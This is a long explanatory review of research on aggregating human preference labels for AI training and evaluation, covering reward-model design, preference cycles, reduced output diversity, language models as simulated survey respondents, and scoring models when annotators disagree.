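| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
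|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, using the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest score the model predicts an answer might get. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a safe answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer ranks higher by mean but lower by 1st percentile, at −2.7 compared with −0.2 for the safe answer. When the researchers used the means, the new models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. Using the 1st percentile lowered agreement on helpfulness by about two percentage points. The researchers tested only the reward models and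 did not train chatbots with them.

A cautious reward model would still leave out the grant information in the student-aid example. Most users lose 1 unit from seeing it, so its 1st percentile is −1, while leaving it out has a value of 0 for everyone. The method protects people from answers that some of them find very bad, but it can also withhold answers that a minority badly needs.

Zhang and colleagues found that the bell-curve method could reduce accuracy much more on other data. On MultiPref, it agreed with annotators' choices only 53% of the time, compared with 66% for an ordinary reward model. Their version also learns from ties and from how strongly each annotator preferred an answer, and it accounts for people judging similar answers alike. It matched the ordinary model's 66% and was better at spotting disputed pairs, succeeding 62% of the time compared with 46%. On HelpSteer2, a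 model that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 succeeded at spotting disputed pairs 65% of the time, but its accuracy was two points below the ordinary model's. These gains are modest and require several detailed labels per pair during training.

### Choosing answers without scores

Sometimes no ranking can represent what a group prefers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of people judging three answers, X, Y and Z. With group sizes chosen to fit the paper's formula, one group (30% of people) prefers Y to X, another (35%) prefers X to Z, and the third (35%) prefers Z to Y. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs, so it picks either answer half the time. Overall, Y beats X with 65% of the votes, while X beats Z and Z beats Y with 67.5% each. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

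A reward model has to rank one answer highest. Here it scores X slightly above the others, so a chatbot that only maximised the score would always answer X. If the first group grew to 36% and the others shrank to 32% each, the chatbot would always answer Y instead.

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which compares two answers and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first. They then look for a chatbot whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other chatbot. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, because if two such chatbots competed, neither could do better by changing its strategy. In practice, they train the chatbot against mixtures of its current and earlier versions, and still penalize it for moving too far from the starting model.

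Without that penalty, the solution in the example is to answer X 35% of the time, Y 35% and Z 30%. Against a chatbot that always answers X, it wins

0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.325 = 0.5

and it also wins half the time against Y or Z. After the change in group sizes, the shares would move only to 32%, 32% and 36%.

Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can.

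Munos and colleagues argue that their method suits a diverse population better than a reward model does. That is true of their example, but it depends on the preferences forming a cycle. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery selects that answer every time. It would always choose blue, defend zoos and leave out the Pell Grant. With only two answers, a 51–49 split is enough to exclude the minority's answer, unless the penalty prevents this.

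The method's value therefore depends partly on how common cycles are. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, if annotators' preferences can take any form, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. But a cycle among mediocre answers does little harm if another answer beats them all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that some of the research on such alternatives is still far from settled practice.

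### What comparisons cannot reveal

Both responses are limited by what people's choices reveal. Suppose half of the annotators choose A and half choose B. They may all be indifferent, or they may be two camps with strong opposing views. A preference model predicts 50% in both cases, and Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish the two. A distributional model may be able to infer the difference from comparisons with other answers, but the result then depends on assumptions such as the bell curve.

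Randomness in people's choices can help, because people who hardly care choose almost at random and their votes partly cancel out. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person gives each answer a value between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability σ(β × (value of A − value of B)), where σ is the logistic function. A larger β means that people choose more consistently.

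In the student-aid example, if the poorer students' gain of 20 units equals 1 on this scale, the richer students' loss is 0.05. At β = 5, the richer students choose the answer without the grant only 56% of the time, while the poorer students choose the answer with it 99% of the time. The answer with the grant therefore wins with 55% of the votes. At β = 20, the richer students choose more consistently, and that answer's share falls to 42%. Small preferences can therefore outweigh large ones when people act on the small ones consistently.

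Gölz and colleagues use this model to calculate how much average benefit a method can lose in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison and β is 5, the best possible answer can have about 2.5 times the average benefit of what a method chooses, whichever method is used. Nash learning never does worse than this, so its guarantee is the best possible. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) uses a similar model, in which people rank all the answers, and puts the ratio at no more than 5.1 for both the Borda count and Copeland's rule.

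RLHF's guarantee gets much worse once developers add the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss can then grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some choices of answer pairs. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much an ordinary chatbot loses.

More informative questions would help both approaches. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons from each person can reveal what types of people there are and how common each type is. The time people take to choose may also show how much they care.

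### The case for Borda

An and Du say the problem with the Borda count is that developers often adopt it unintentionally, not that it is necessarily a bad rule. It gives every answer a single score, limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and often finds an answer that most people can accept. That is probably good enough for choosing between two recipe formats.

Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, makes a more general argument for the Borda count. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that a group's choice between two options must not depend on how people rank any others. Maskin considers this condition too strict because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people feel. He relaxes it just enough to allow that, and proves that the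 Borda count is the only rule that meets the relaxed condition and several other standard ones.

The Borda count estimates how strongly someone prefers one option to another from the number of options they rank between the two. Someone who puts five candidates between their favourite and its rival probably cares more about the choice than someone who puts none. This is a reasonable guess in an election with a fixed list of candidates, but it is weaker for a chatbot, where the answers in between may just be paraphrases, as in the zoo example. A developer who relies on Maskin's argument should therefore check which answers go into the comparisons and remove near-copies.

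## Do these models give less varied answers than people do?

Training on pooled preferences can make a chatbot almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of people prefer. If that happens with many requests, chatbots should give less varied answers than people do. They often do, but pooled preferences are only one possible cause, and some models' answers vary more than people's.

### Requests with many good answers

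In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 real chatbot requests that have no single right answer. More than half asked for creative writing, and others asked for ideas or explanations. The researchers tested more than 70 language models on 100 of these requests and discuss 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness.

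To compare two answers, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their 1,250 answers fell mainly into two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

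These scores don't show that people would give more varied answers, because the study had no human answers to the same requests. Fifty people given the same request might often choose a river too. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs respond to different requests, so they have no topic in common. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites more direct evidence, a study that found a seven- to ninefold gap in plot diversity between human and model stories.

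Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect that a request can have several good answers. For 50 of the requests, they collected 18,750 ratings of single answers on a scale of 1 to 5 and 12,500 comparisons between two answers, with 25 annotators judging each answer or pair. They then compared these judgements with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language models acting as judges. The models' scores followed the average human rating less closely when annotators rated the answers about equally good or when they disagreed about an answer.

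Part of that drop is unavoidable. If several answers have almost the same average rating, chance differences between annotators can change their order, so even a perfect scoring model would match the order less well. Disagreement also makes the averages less precise. With 25 annotators, an average is typically off by 0.1 if the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 0.3 if the standard deviation is 1.5. The result still matters for training, because a reward model that scores two equally popular answers differently will train the chatbot to favour one of them.

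### Do annotators prefer familiar text?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace much of the lost variety to what they call typicality bias. People tend to like text that seems familiar, as psychologists had already found in other settings, so annotators choose the more conventional of two answers even when it isn't better.

We can write this bias as a small bonus in the reward model's score:

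score = quality + α × ln(starting probability)

The starting probability is how likely the answer was before preference training, which serves as a measure of how familiar it is, and α is the strength of the bias. With optimisation of strength *b*, the earlier formula for the best chatbot then makes each answer's probability proportional to

starting probability^(1 + αb) × e^(b × quality)

If all the answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for each, so only the first factor matters. Suppose a model starts with three equally funny jokes about coffee and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.1, the bias is so weak that annotators would pick the first joke over the third only 52% of the time. At b = 10, the exponent is 2 and the chatbot tells the first joke 66% of the time. At b = 100, the exponent is 11 and the chatbot tells it 99.6% of the time.

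This can happen without any averaging. A single annotator with the bias would have the same effect, and hiring more annotators wouldn't help because they share it.

According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), annotators in existing preference data tended to favour the answer to which a base model (one without any later training) assigned a higher probability, even when the two answers were matched on correctness. This fits the theory, but the more probable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised, and people have good reason to prefer that.

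The proposed remedy needs no retraining. The user asks for several jokes and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A model that usually repeats one joke has to produce others to complete the list. It might give one joke a probability of 0.35 and another 0.25, and a program then picks a joke at random using those probabilities.

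Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this idea on the names of fictional characters, using 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Language models overuse names such as Elara and Elias. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average. The researchers had each model write a story with blanks for the names and then propose five sets of names with probabilities. Picking a set at random cut repetition by 89% on average. When they also penalised names that the model had already used a lot, the rate of shared first names fell to 0.4%. Banning the overused names was less effective, because the models started to repeat other names and invented more unnatural ones.

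Asking for a list may increase variety more than asking for probabilities does. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

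### Which stage of training removes variety?

Developers first train a language model to continue text from the web and other sources. They then usually fine-tune it on example answers, train it on preferences, and apply reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines where variety disappears in Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers publish a version from each stage.

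Two branches of the family, Think and Instruct, went through the same training stages with different data. Think learned from reasoning examples that two other language models had written. Instruct started from the fine-tuned version of Think and learned from a wider range of sources. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table below shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

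| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Most of the loss came from fine-tuning, before these models had any preference training of their own, so typicality bias among annotators can't have caused it directly. The models that wrote the example answers may still have passed on a bias from their own training. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce variety either. A third branch kept 93% of the base model's variety after going straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards for results that a program can check, such as correct mathematics.

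The amount of preference training matters less here than what the model learned before it. Preference training removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had little variety left by that stage. This may explain why earlier studies attributed the loss of variety to different training stages. Skobelev and colleagues cite one study in which learning from human feedback made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of answers when models followed instructions.

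Training on web text can't explain most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3, because the base model still gave varied answers. Such training may help explain why different companies' models give similar answers, since they learn from overlapping text and sometimes from one another's output. Jiang and colleagues mention both possibilities but didn't test them. Some habits come from a much smaller set of texts. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study that traced one model's recurring use of the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

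Changing how a trained model generates text has recovered little of the lost variety. Jiang and colleagues tried a much higher randomness setting with a method that keeps the text coherent, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, which lowered accuracy and left the answers about as similar as before.

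Some of the lost variety was in incorrect outputs. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a programming test. Less variety can also come with better writing. A language model judge rated stories from the final Think and Instruct models better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, though the stories' variety had fallen by 63%. This training helps a reader who wants one good story, but not a magazine that wants a hundred different ones.

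### Language models as survey respondents

Surveys make it easier to compare models with people, because both choose from the same options. Researchers and companies increasingly use language models in place of human respondents. They give the model a persona, such as a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town, and ask how she would answer a question. Repeating this with many personas produces a simulated sample.

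If we want to predict one person's answer, the typical answer for people like them is a sensible choice. A simulated sample also needs to reflect how much people's answers vary. If a thousand simulated people all give the typical answer for their group, the sample has too little variety, even if each answer is the best possible guess.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts about a participant, including country, age, education, health and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions as these personas, on topics such as trust, immigration and religion, and the researchers compared the answers with those of the real participants.

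The models' average answers were often wrong. Across the 15 questions, Gemini's averages differed from people's by a mean of 0.44 standard deviations, and GPT-5-mini's by 0.50. Both models overstated people's interest in politics and support for income redistribution, and understated how religious they were. The models' answers also clustered on one option. On interest in politics, 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", compared with 33% of people's. One person in five said they had no interest at all, compared with one in a thousand simulated respondents.

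Suchecki and Florès then measured how much of the variation in people's answers the personas could explain. The table below gives the results as a percentage of the variance, averaged over the questions.

| | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 19.2 | 61.7 | 46.8 |
| Not explained | 80.8 | 25.5 | 14.7 |
| Total | 100 | 87.2 | 61.5 |

Averaging alone would produce a different pattern. If a model always gave the average answer for people with the same persona, its answers would have a total variance of 19.2%, all of it between personas. Both models gave fairly similar answers within a persona, but greatly exaggerated the differences between personas. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions. In particular, it overstated how much people with different values disagree about whether children should learn obedience.

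The simulated answers also correlated only weakly with those of the individual people behind the personas (0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini). The researchers' estimate of the average answer for each persona had a correlation of 0.44 with the same people's answers, so a simple statistical model would have predicted them better.

### Too consistent, and too divided

A simulated sample can match people's answers to each question and still get the correlations between answers wrong. In real surveys, someone's opinion on climate policy only weakly predicts their opinion on health care for veterans. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested three models on three American surveys in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Party identification explained 2.5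 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in people's, and simulated members of the same party differed too little from one another. The newest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, had the most extreme result on every measure, though the researchers tested it on only one of the surveys and had it answer all the questions at once.

Suchecki and Florès found the same problem in Europe. They calculated the effective number of independent dimensions in the answers to their 15 questions, which would be 15 if the answers were unrelated. It was 9.7 for people and just over 5 for each model.

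Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared simulated respondents with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. They tested four models on 10 questions from an American survey and 16 questions about values from a survey of 63 countries. The results below are for a prompt that asked for a single answer.

| | American survey | 63-country survey |
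|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 58.7% correct | 24.9% correct |
| Worst language model | 49.6% correct | 17.0% correct |
| Lookup table | 58.9% correct | 38.8% correct |

The lookup table had an advantage because the researchers built it from half of the real answers, which a team with no survey data couldn't do. But a team that already has such data gains nothing from these simulations when predicting what an individual will say.

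The errors were worst on questions linked to political identity. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. A company that used such answers to target the group keenest on something would choose the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases, depending on the model.

In these results, language models make people within a group too similar, but they also exaggerate the differences between groups. A simulated Republican and a simulated Democrat disagree more than real ones do, so the usual complaint that language models make everyone sound average is only partly right.

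### Is the persona to blame?

Averaged labels can't easily explain why a model exaggerates differences between groups. Suchecki and Florès point out that training on human feedback could have reduced the variety of their models' answers, but their study doesn't show that it did. They found more direct evidence about the persona prompt: the models relied heavily on whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question. On a question about personal responsibility for climate change, how much the person cared about nature accounted for 62% of what the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% in people's answers. For people, the country they lived in mattered more.

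A persona that lists a few facts may therefore lead a model to treat all of them as decisive. When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential facts for each question, the persona explained about half as much of the variation. The list of values also came just before the question in every prompt, which may have made the models rely on it more. The researchers didn't try other orders.

Asking the same persona again doesn't recover the missing differences between people. GPT-5-mini's answers varied a little between runs, but this was only 12% of the variation among people that the persona left unexplained. More randomness isn't a good substitute either. Bang and colleagues tried higher randomness settings, invented life stories and instructions to give mixed opinions. These changes made opinions on different issues less correlated, but mainly by making each simulated person less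 consistent. On one survey, people mostly gave the same answers ten days later, while the adjusted personas for one of the models were only 33% to 59% as consistent as the people were.

Bang and colleagues then randomly assigned each persona a fixed level of interest in politics, a set of values, and issues on which it departed from its party's usual position. They also adjusted the answers to match known totals for each party. On the same survey and model, the correlation between opinions on unrelated issues fell from 1.73 times that of real people to 1.10 times. The new personas were also 95% as consistent as real people. When the researchers made the older kinds of persona equally consistent and adjusted their answers to the same party totals, their errors in the correlations between answers were at least a third larger than the new personas' errors. The language model and its training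 data hadn't changed, so the original personas must have caused part of the problem. But because the added traits were random, they made the simulated population more realistic and gave no information about any particular person.

The form of the question matters too. Chen and colleagues also asked models for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice. On a scale where 0 means two distributions are identical, this reduced the gap between the models' and people's answers to the American survey from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. The models could describe how divided people were, but their answers did not reflect that division when each simulated person had to choose one.

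### Where simulation works

Simulated respondents are most useful for questions about a whole population. Suchecki and Florès cite a study of 57 surveys about personal-care products in which simulated answers ranked the products almost as reliably as a second survey of people would have. The researchers collected the simulated opinions as free text and then converted them to ratings.

More information about each person also helps. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain and asked about retirement and money. One version of each persona contained seven demographic facts, and the other also contained the person's answers to about 175 other survey questions. With demographics alone, answers clustered around the population average, and the simulated people knew too much about finance, making too few mistakes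 and seldom saying "don't know". The longer personas reduced both problems but didn't eliminate them.

Garzón and colleagues also tried to reproduce an American study of retirement saving, which had found that attitudes to the future, risk tolerance and financial knowledge affect saving in combination. Both kinds of persona reproduced the separate effects, but only the longer ones reproduced the combined effects, and some of those effects had the wrong size or direction. The researchers mention earlier work in which personas built from interviews were also more accurate than demographic ones.

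A detailed persona still doesn't make a reliable copy of someone. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 studies that used extensive data about each person, in which simulated and real answers correlated at only about 0.2 on average. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models against a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about change at work, engagement and performance. On their score, which combined six measures of realism, the same people's real answers got 0.89, the best language model got 0.81, and a statistical model that had learned only from other employees' answers got 0.82. Giving the language models examples of real people's answers didn't close the gap.

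Fine-tuning on real answers can restore variety. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two respondents from the same group give the same answer. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four options. The chance that two of them match is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

If a model's answers split 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, the chance that two of them match is 0.54, which is 1.8 times as high. For three of the four small models that the researchers tested on three large surveys, the typical ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9. They then fine-tuned the models on individual people's answers using cross-entropy, which rewards a model for reproducing the split in those answers. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. The fourth model's ratio started close to 1 and moved away from it at first, so fine-tuning on a small set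 of examples can make the ratio worse.

The same method also made computer programs less varied where needed. Two of the models started out writing more varied programs than people did, and fine-tuning brought them closer to the human level. Low variety is therefore not built into language models. However, a model can have a ratio of 1 and still favor different answers than people do. For example, it could choose an option 40% of the time when only 10% of people chose it, and choose the most popular option only 10% of the time.

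### When people write with a model

Language models can also reduce variety in what people write. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. After ChatGPT's release, writing complexity varied less among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, though the abstracts had already been growing more alike. The researchers also had three older models polish texts that people wrote before the release. This generally reduced the variation in complexity, by 21% to 50% in the statistically significant results, but one model made the abstracts more varied when asked to correct their grammar. Polishing also made it harder for software to infer traits such as age or personality from the text, and accuracy scores fell by an average of six points.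 That could protect privacy, but it could also hide signs of depression. By the study's measure, the polished texts kept nearly all of their meaning. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language* found large changes in meaning when models revised essays in response to human feedback, so the effect on meaning probably depends on how much the writer asks the model to change.

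## How can you tell that averaging has hidden a failure?

Teams often test a model by counting how often its answers match the majority label. Common, easy items dominate that figure. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test items are ordinary and 100 are of an unusual kind. A model that matches the majority label on 98% of the ordinary items and 40% of the unusual ones has an overall accuracy of 92.2%. A model that matches it on 95% of the ordinary items and 67% of the unusual ones has the same overall accuracy, although it is much better at the unusual items.

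The majority labels can also contain mistakes that most of the annotators make. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, 200 showed a disease, but the majority of three annotators flagged only 70 of those and wrongly flagged 71 others. Suppose a new detector finds all 200 and raises no false alarms. Measured against the majority labels, it has a precision of 35%, a sensitivity of 50% and an accuracy of 98.0%. Software that calls every scan healthy has a higher accuracy, 98.6%, even though it misses all 200 cases.

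Reference labels can be wrong even when they don't come from a vote. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes large collections of X-rays whose labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports. The software labelled one X-ray as pneumonia although the report said there was nothing to suggest it. When two radiologists checked samples from two of these collections, they disagreed with many of the labels.

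### How well could another expert do?

A model's score means little unless we know what a competent person would score on the same test. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from how often experts agree. If a share *p* of experts choose the majority label for an item, the paper assumes that another expert will choose it with probability *p*, so that expert's expected accuracy on the item is also *p*.

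If experts split 60–40 on every item, another expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 items. If they split 90–10, the chance is 99%. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing matches the majority half the time in both cases, so the expert's expected lead over guessing is 40 percentage points on the 90–10 items but only 10 on the 60–40 items.

Precision can be low even when experts mostly agree. If the majority marks a share *m* of the items as positive, another expert's expected precision is

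mp / (mp + (1 − m)(1 − p))

With p = 0.9 and m = 0.01, the expert flags 90 of the 100 positive items in a set of 10,000, and 990 of the 9,900 negative ones. The expert's precision is therefore 90/1,080, or about 8%, so a model with the same precision might be as good as an expert.

However, the formula assumes that experts disagree with the majority equally often on positive and negative items, but most healthy scans may be easy to recognise. If the expert wrongly flagged only 1% of the negative items, there would be 99 false alarms and the precision would be 48%. A team should measure the two error rates separately before excusing low precision.

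### Radiologists and models on the same X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues tested their idea on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the reference labels, and the researchers compared three other radiologists with GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini. Newer models have since replaced all four. The figures below are Gemini 3's accuracy and the three radiologists' average accuracy, grouped by how the five reference radiologists voted.

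| Finding | Vote | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, such as tubes | 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| | 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 3 points |
| | 4–1 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 7 points |
| | 5–0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 7 points |

The gap is smallest on the most disputed images because the radiologists' accuracy falls there, not because the model does particularly well. A tester who used only disputed images could conclude that the model was nearly as good as a radiologist.

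The researchers also stress a difference in F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists and Gemini 3 had similar F1 scores overall (0.68 and 0.66), but not on the unanimous images (0.70 and 0.35). Only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart, so this contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The radiologists' lead was already visible in overall accuracy, which was 81% for them and 75% for Gemini 3.

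A larger test, on 9,815 sentence pairs with five labels each, gives firmer evidence that disputed items make models look alike. The accuracies of four language models ranged from 69% to 89% on the unanimous pairs, but only from 50% to 61% on pairs whose labels split 3–2.

Testers should therefore report results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of items at each level. Five votes measure agreement only roughly. If 80% of all experts would give an item the same label, five of them will be unanimous 33% of the time, split 4–1 42% of the time and split 3–2 26% of the time. Majority voting itself also causes part of the drop in accuracy on disputed items, such as the gap on the HateXplain posts.

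### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

Elangovan and colleagues assume that the majority label is the right answer and limit their claims to questions where that is reasonable. For many medical questions it isn't, because a biopsy can prove the majority wrong. Suppose five annotators each independently have a 60% chance of being right. Their majority is right 68% of the time, so an expert who is always right would agree with it only 68% of the time.

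Grouping results by agreement can't reveal mistakes that everyone shares, because those items end up in the group that looks most certain. The medical answers, for example, contained some planted errors that every annotator missed. Elangovan and colleagues treat a doctor who settles a disagreement as one more opinion. That makes sense if the doctor sees the same image as the other annotators, but not if the doctor also has a biopsy result.

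A tester can look for shared mistakes by checking a random sample of unanimous items against better evidence. The sample may need to be large. In the scan example, nobody flagged 43 of the diseased scans. These were more than a fifth of all disease cases but only 0.5% of the unflagged scans, so a random sample of 300 unflagged scans would contain one or two of them on average.

### Scoring against settled opinions

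*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argued that tests should take disagreement into account, and that it affects even tasks that seem objective. The paper traced disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to separate people's settled opinions from their lapses. They define an annotator's primary label as the one the annotator would give most often if they judged the same item many times.

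The method starts with items that the same person labelled twice. If an annotator departs from their primary label with probability *f* and there are two possible labels, their two answers differ with probability

r = 2f(1 − f), so f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In one group of comments with votes of about 60–40, repeated answers differed 29% of the time, which makes *f* about 0.18. The method then estimates what the vote would have been without these lapses. A label that received a share *p* of the votes gets a corrected share of

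(p − f) / (1 − 2f)

This changes a 60–40 vote to about 65–35. Finally, the method draws labels from the corrected shares and compares the model's answer with each one. If there are no repeated labels, it can estimate *f* from how well patterns among annotators predict each person's answers.

Gordon and colleagues tried this on a model that detects toxic comments. ROC AUC in the table is the probability that the model gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one.

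| | Against majority labels | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Sensitivity | 0.827 | 0.499 |

Most of the model's large drop came from disagreement among people, so it doesn't show that the model was bad. An imaginary model that always gave the majority's answer would have a perfect score before the correction and a ROC AUC of only 0.73 after it. The real model's corrected score was almost as high. On photographs of everyday objects, where people disagree less, the imaginary model still had an accuracy of 91% after the correction.

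Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had judged the same comment at least three times. The correction closed 27% of the gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy calculated against each person's most frequent answer, so it removed only part of the error. It also can't correct mistakes caused by ignorance, because someone who has never seen a coded insult will miss it every time, and the method will treat that consistent answer as a settled opinion.

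### Finding the rare cases

A tester should report sensitivity for each rare class, along with precision and the number of cases. If a model finds eight of ten cases, the standard error of its sensitivity is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or 13 percentage points. If it finds 80 of 100, the standard error is 4 points. At a prevalence of 1%, the tester would need about 10,000 randomly chosen items to get 100 cases. The tester can add known cases instead, but must then recalculate precision for the true prevalence.

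A high ROC AUC doesn't rule out a hidden failure. Rafferty and Rajan point out that it doesn't show how a model performs at the threshold a hospital would use, or reflect the different consequences of a missed case and a false alarm. Sensitivity can also miss failures, because it counts only the cases that the reference labels contain.

### Predicting the split

If people disagree for good reasons, a tester can compare the model's predicted distribution with the soft label. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the two probabilities for each label. The Wasserstein distance multiplies each bit of misplaced probability by how far it would have to move along the scale.

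For the comment that 60% of annotators scored 1 for harm and 40% scored 5, one model predicts 60% on 1 and 40% on 4, and another predicts 60% on 1 and 40% on 2. Both predictions have a Manhattan distance of 0.8 from the annotators' distribution, but their Wasserstein distances are 0.4 and 1.2. The Wasserstein distance is therefore better for scales, and the Manhattan distance suits unordered categories.

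*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used both measures. It was the third edition of Learning with Disagreements, a series of contests for models that predict human disagreement, and fifteen teams took part. Teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item in one task and each annotator's own label in the other. The baseline always predicted the most frequent distribution or label from the training data. Lower scores are better.

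| Dataset | Annotators per item | Distribution: baseline | Distribution: best team | Individuals: baseline | Individuals: best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 4 to 6 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Irony | Usually about 5 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 3.23 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Sentence inference | Usually 4 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The rows aren't comparable, partly because the paraphrase scale runs from −5 to 5 and the sarcasm scale from 1 to 6. Within each row, the best team beat the baseline, though only narrowly when predicting individuals' judgements of irony. The irony dataset had 506 annotators, while the same four people labelled all the paraphrases and sentence pairs, which gave teams more chance to learn their habits. The leading systems also used the explanations those four people wrote. The three teams with the best overall results predicted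 individual labels first and then combined them into a distribution.

Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest doesn't show how well the systems would predict labels from new annotators.

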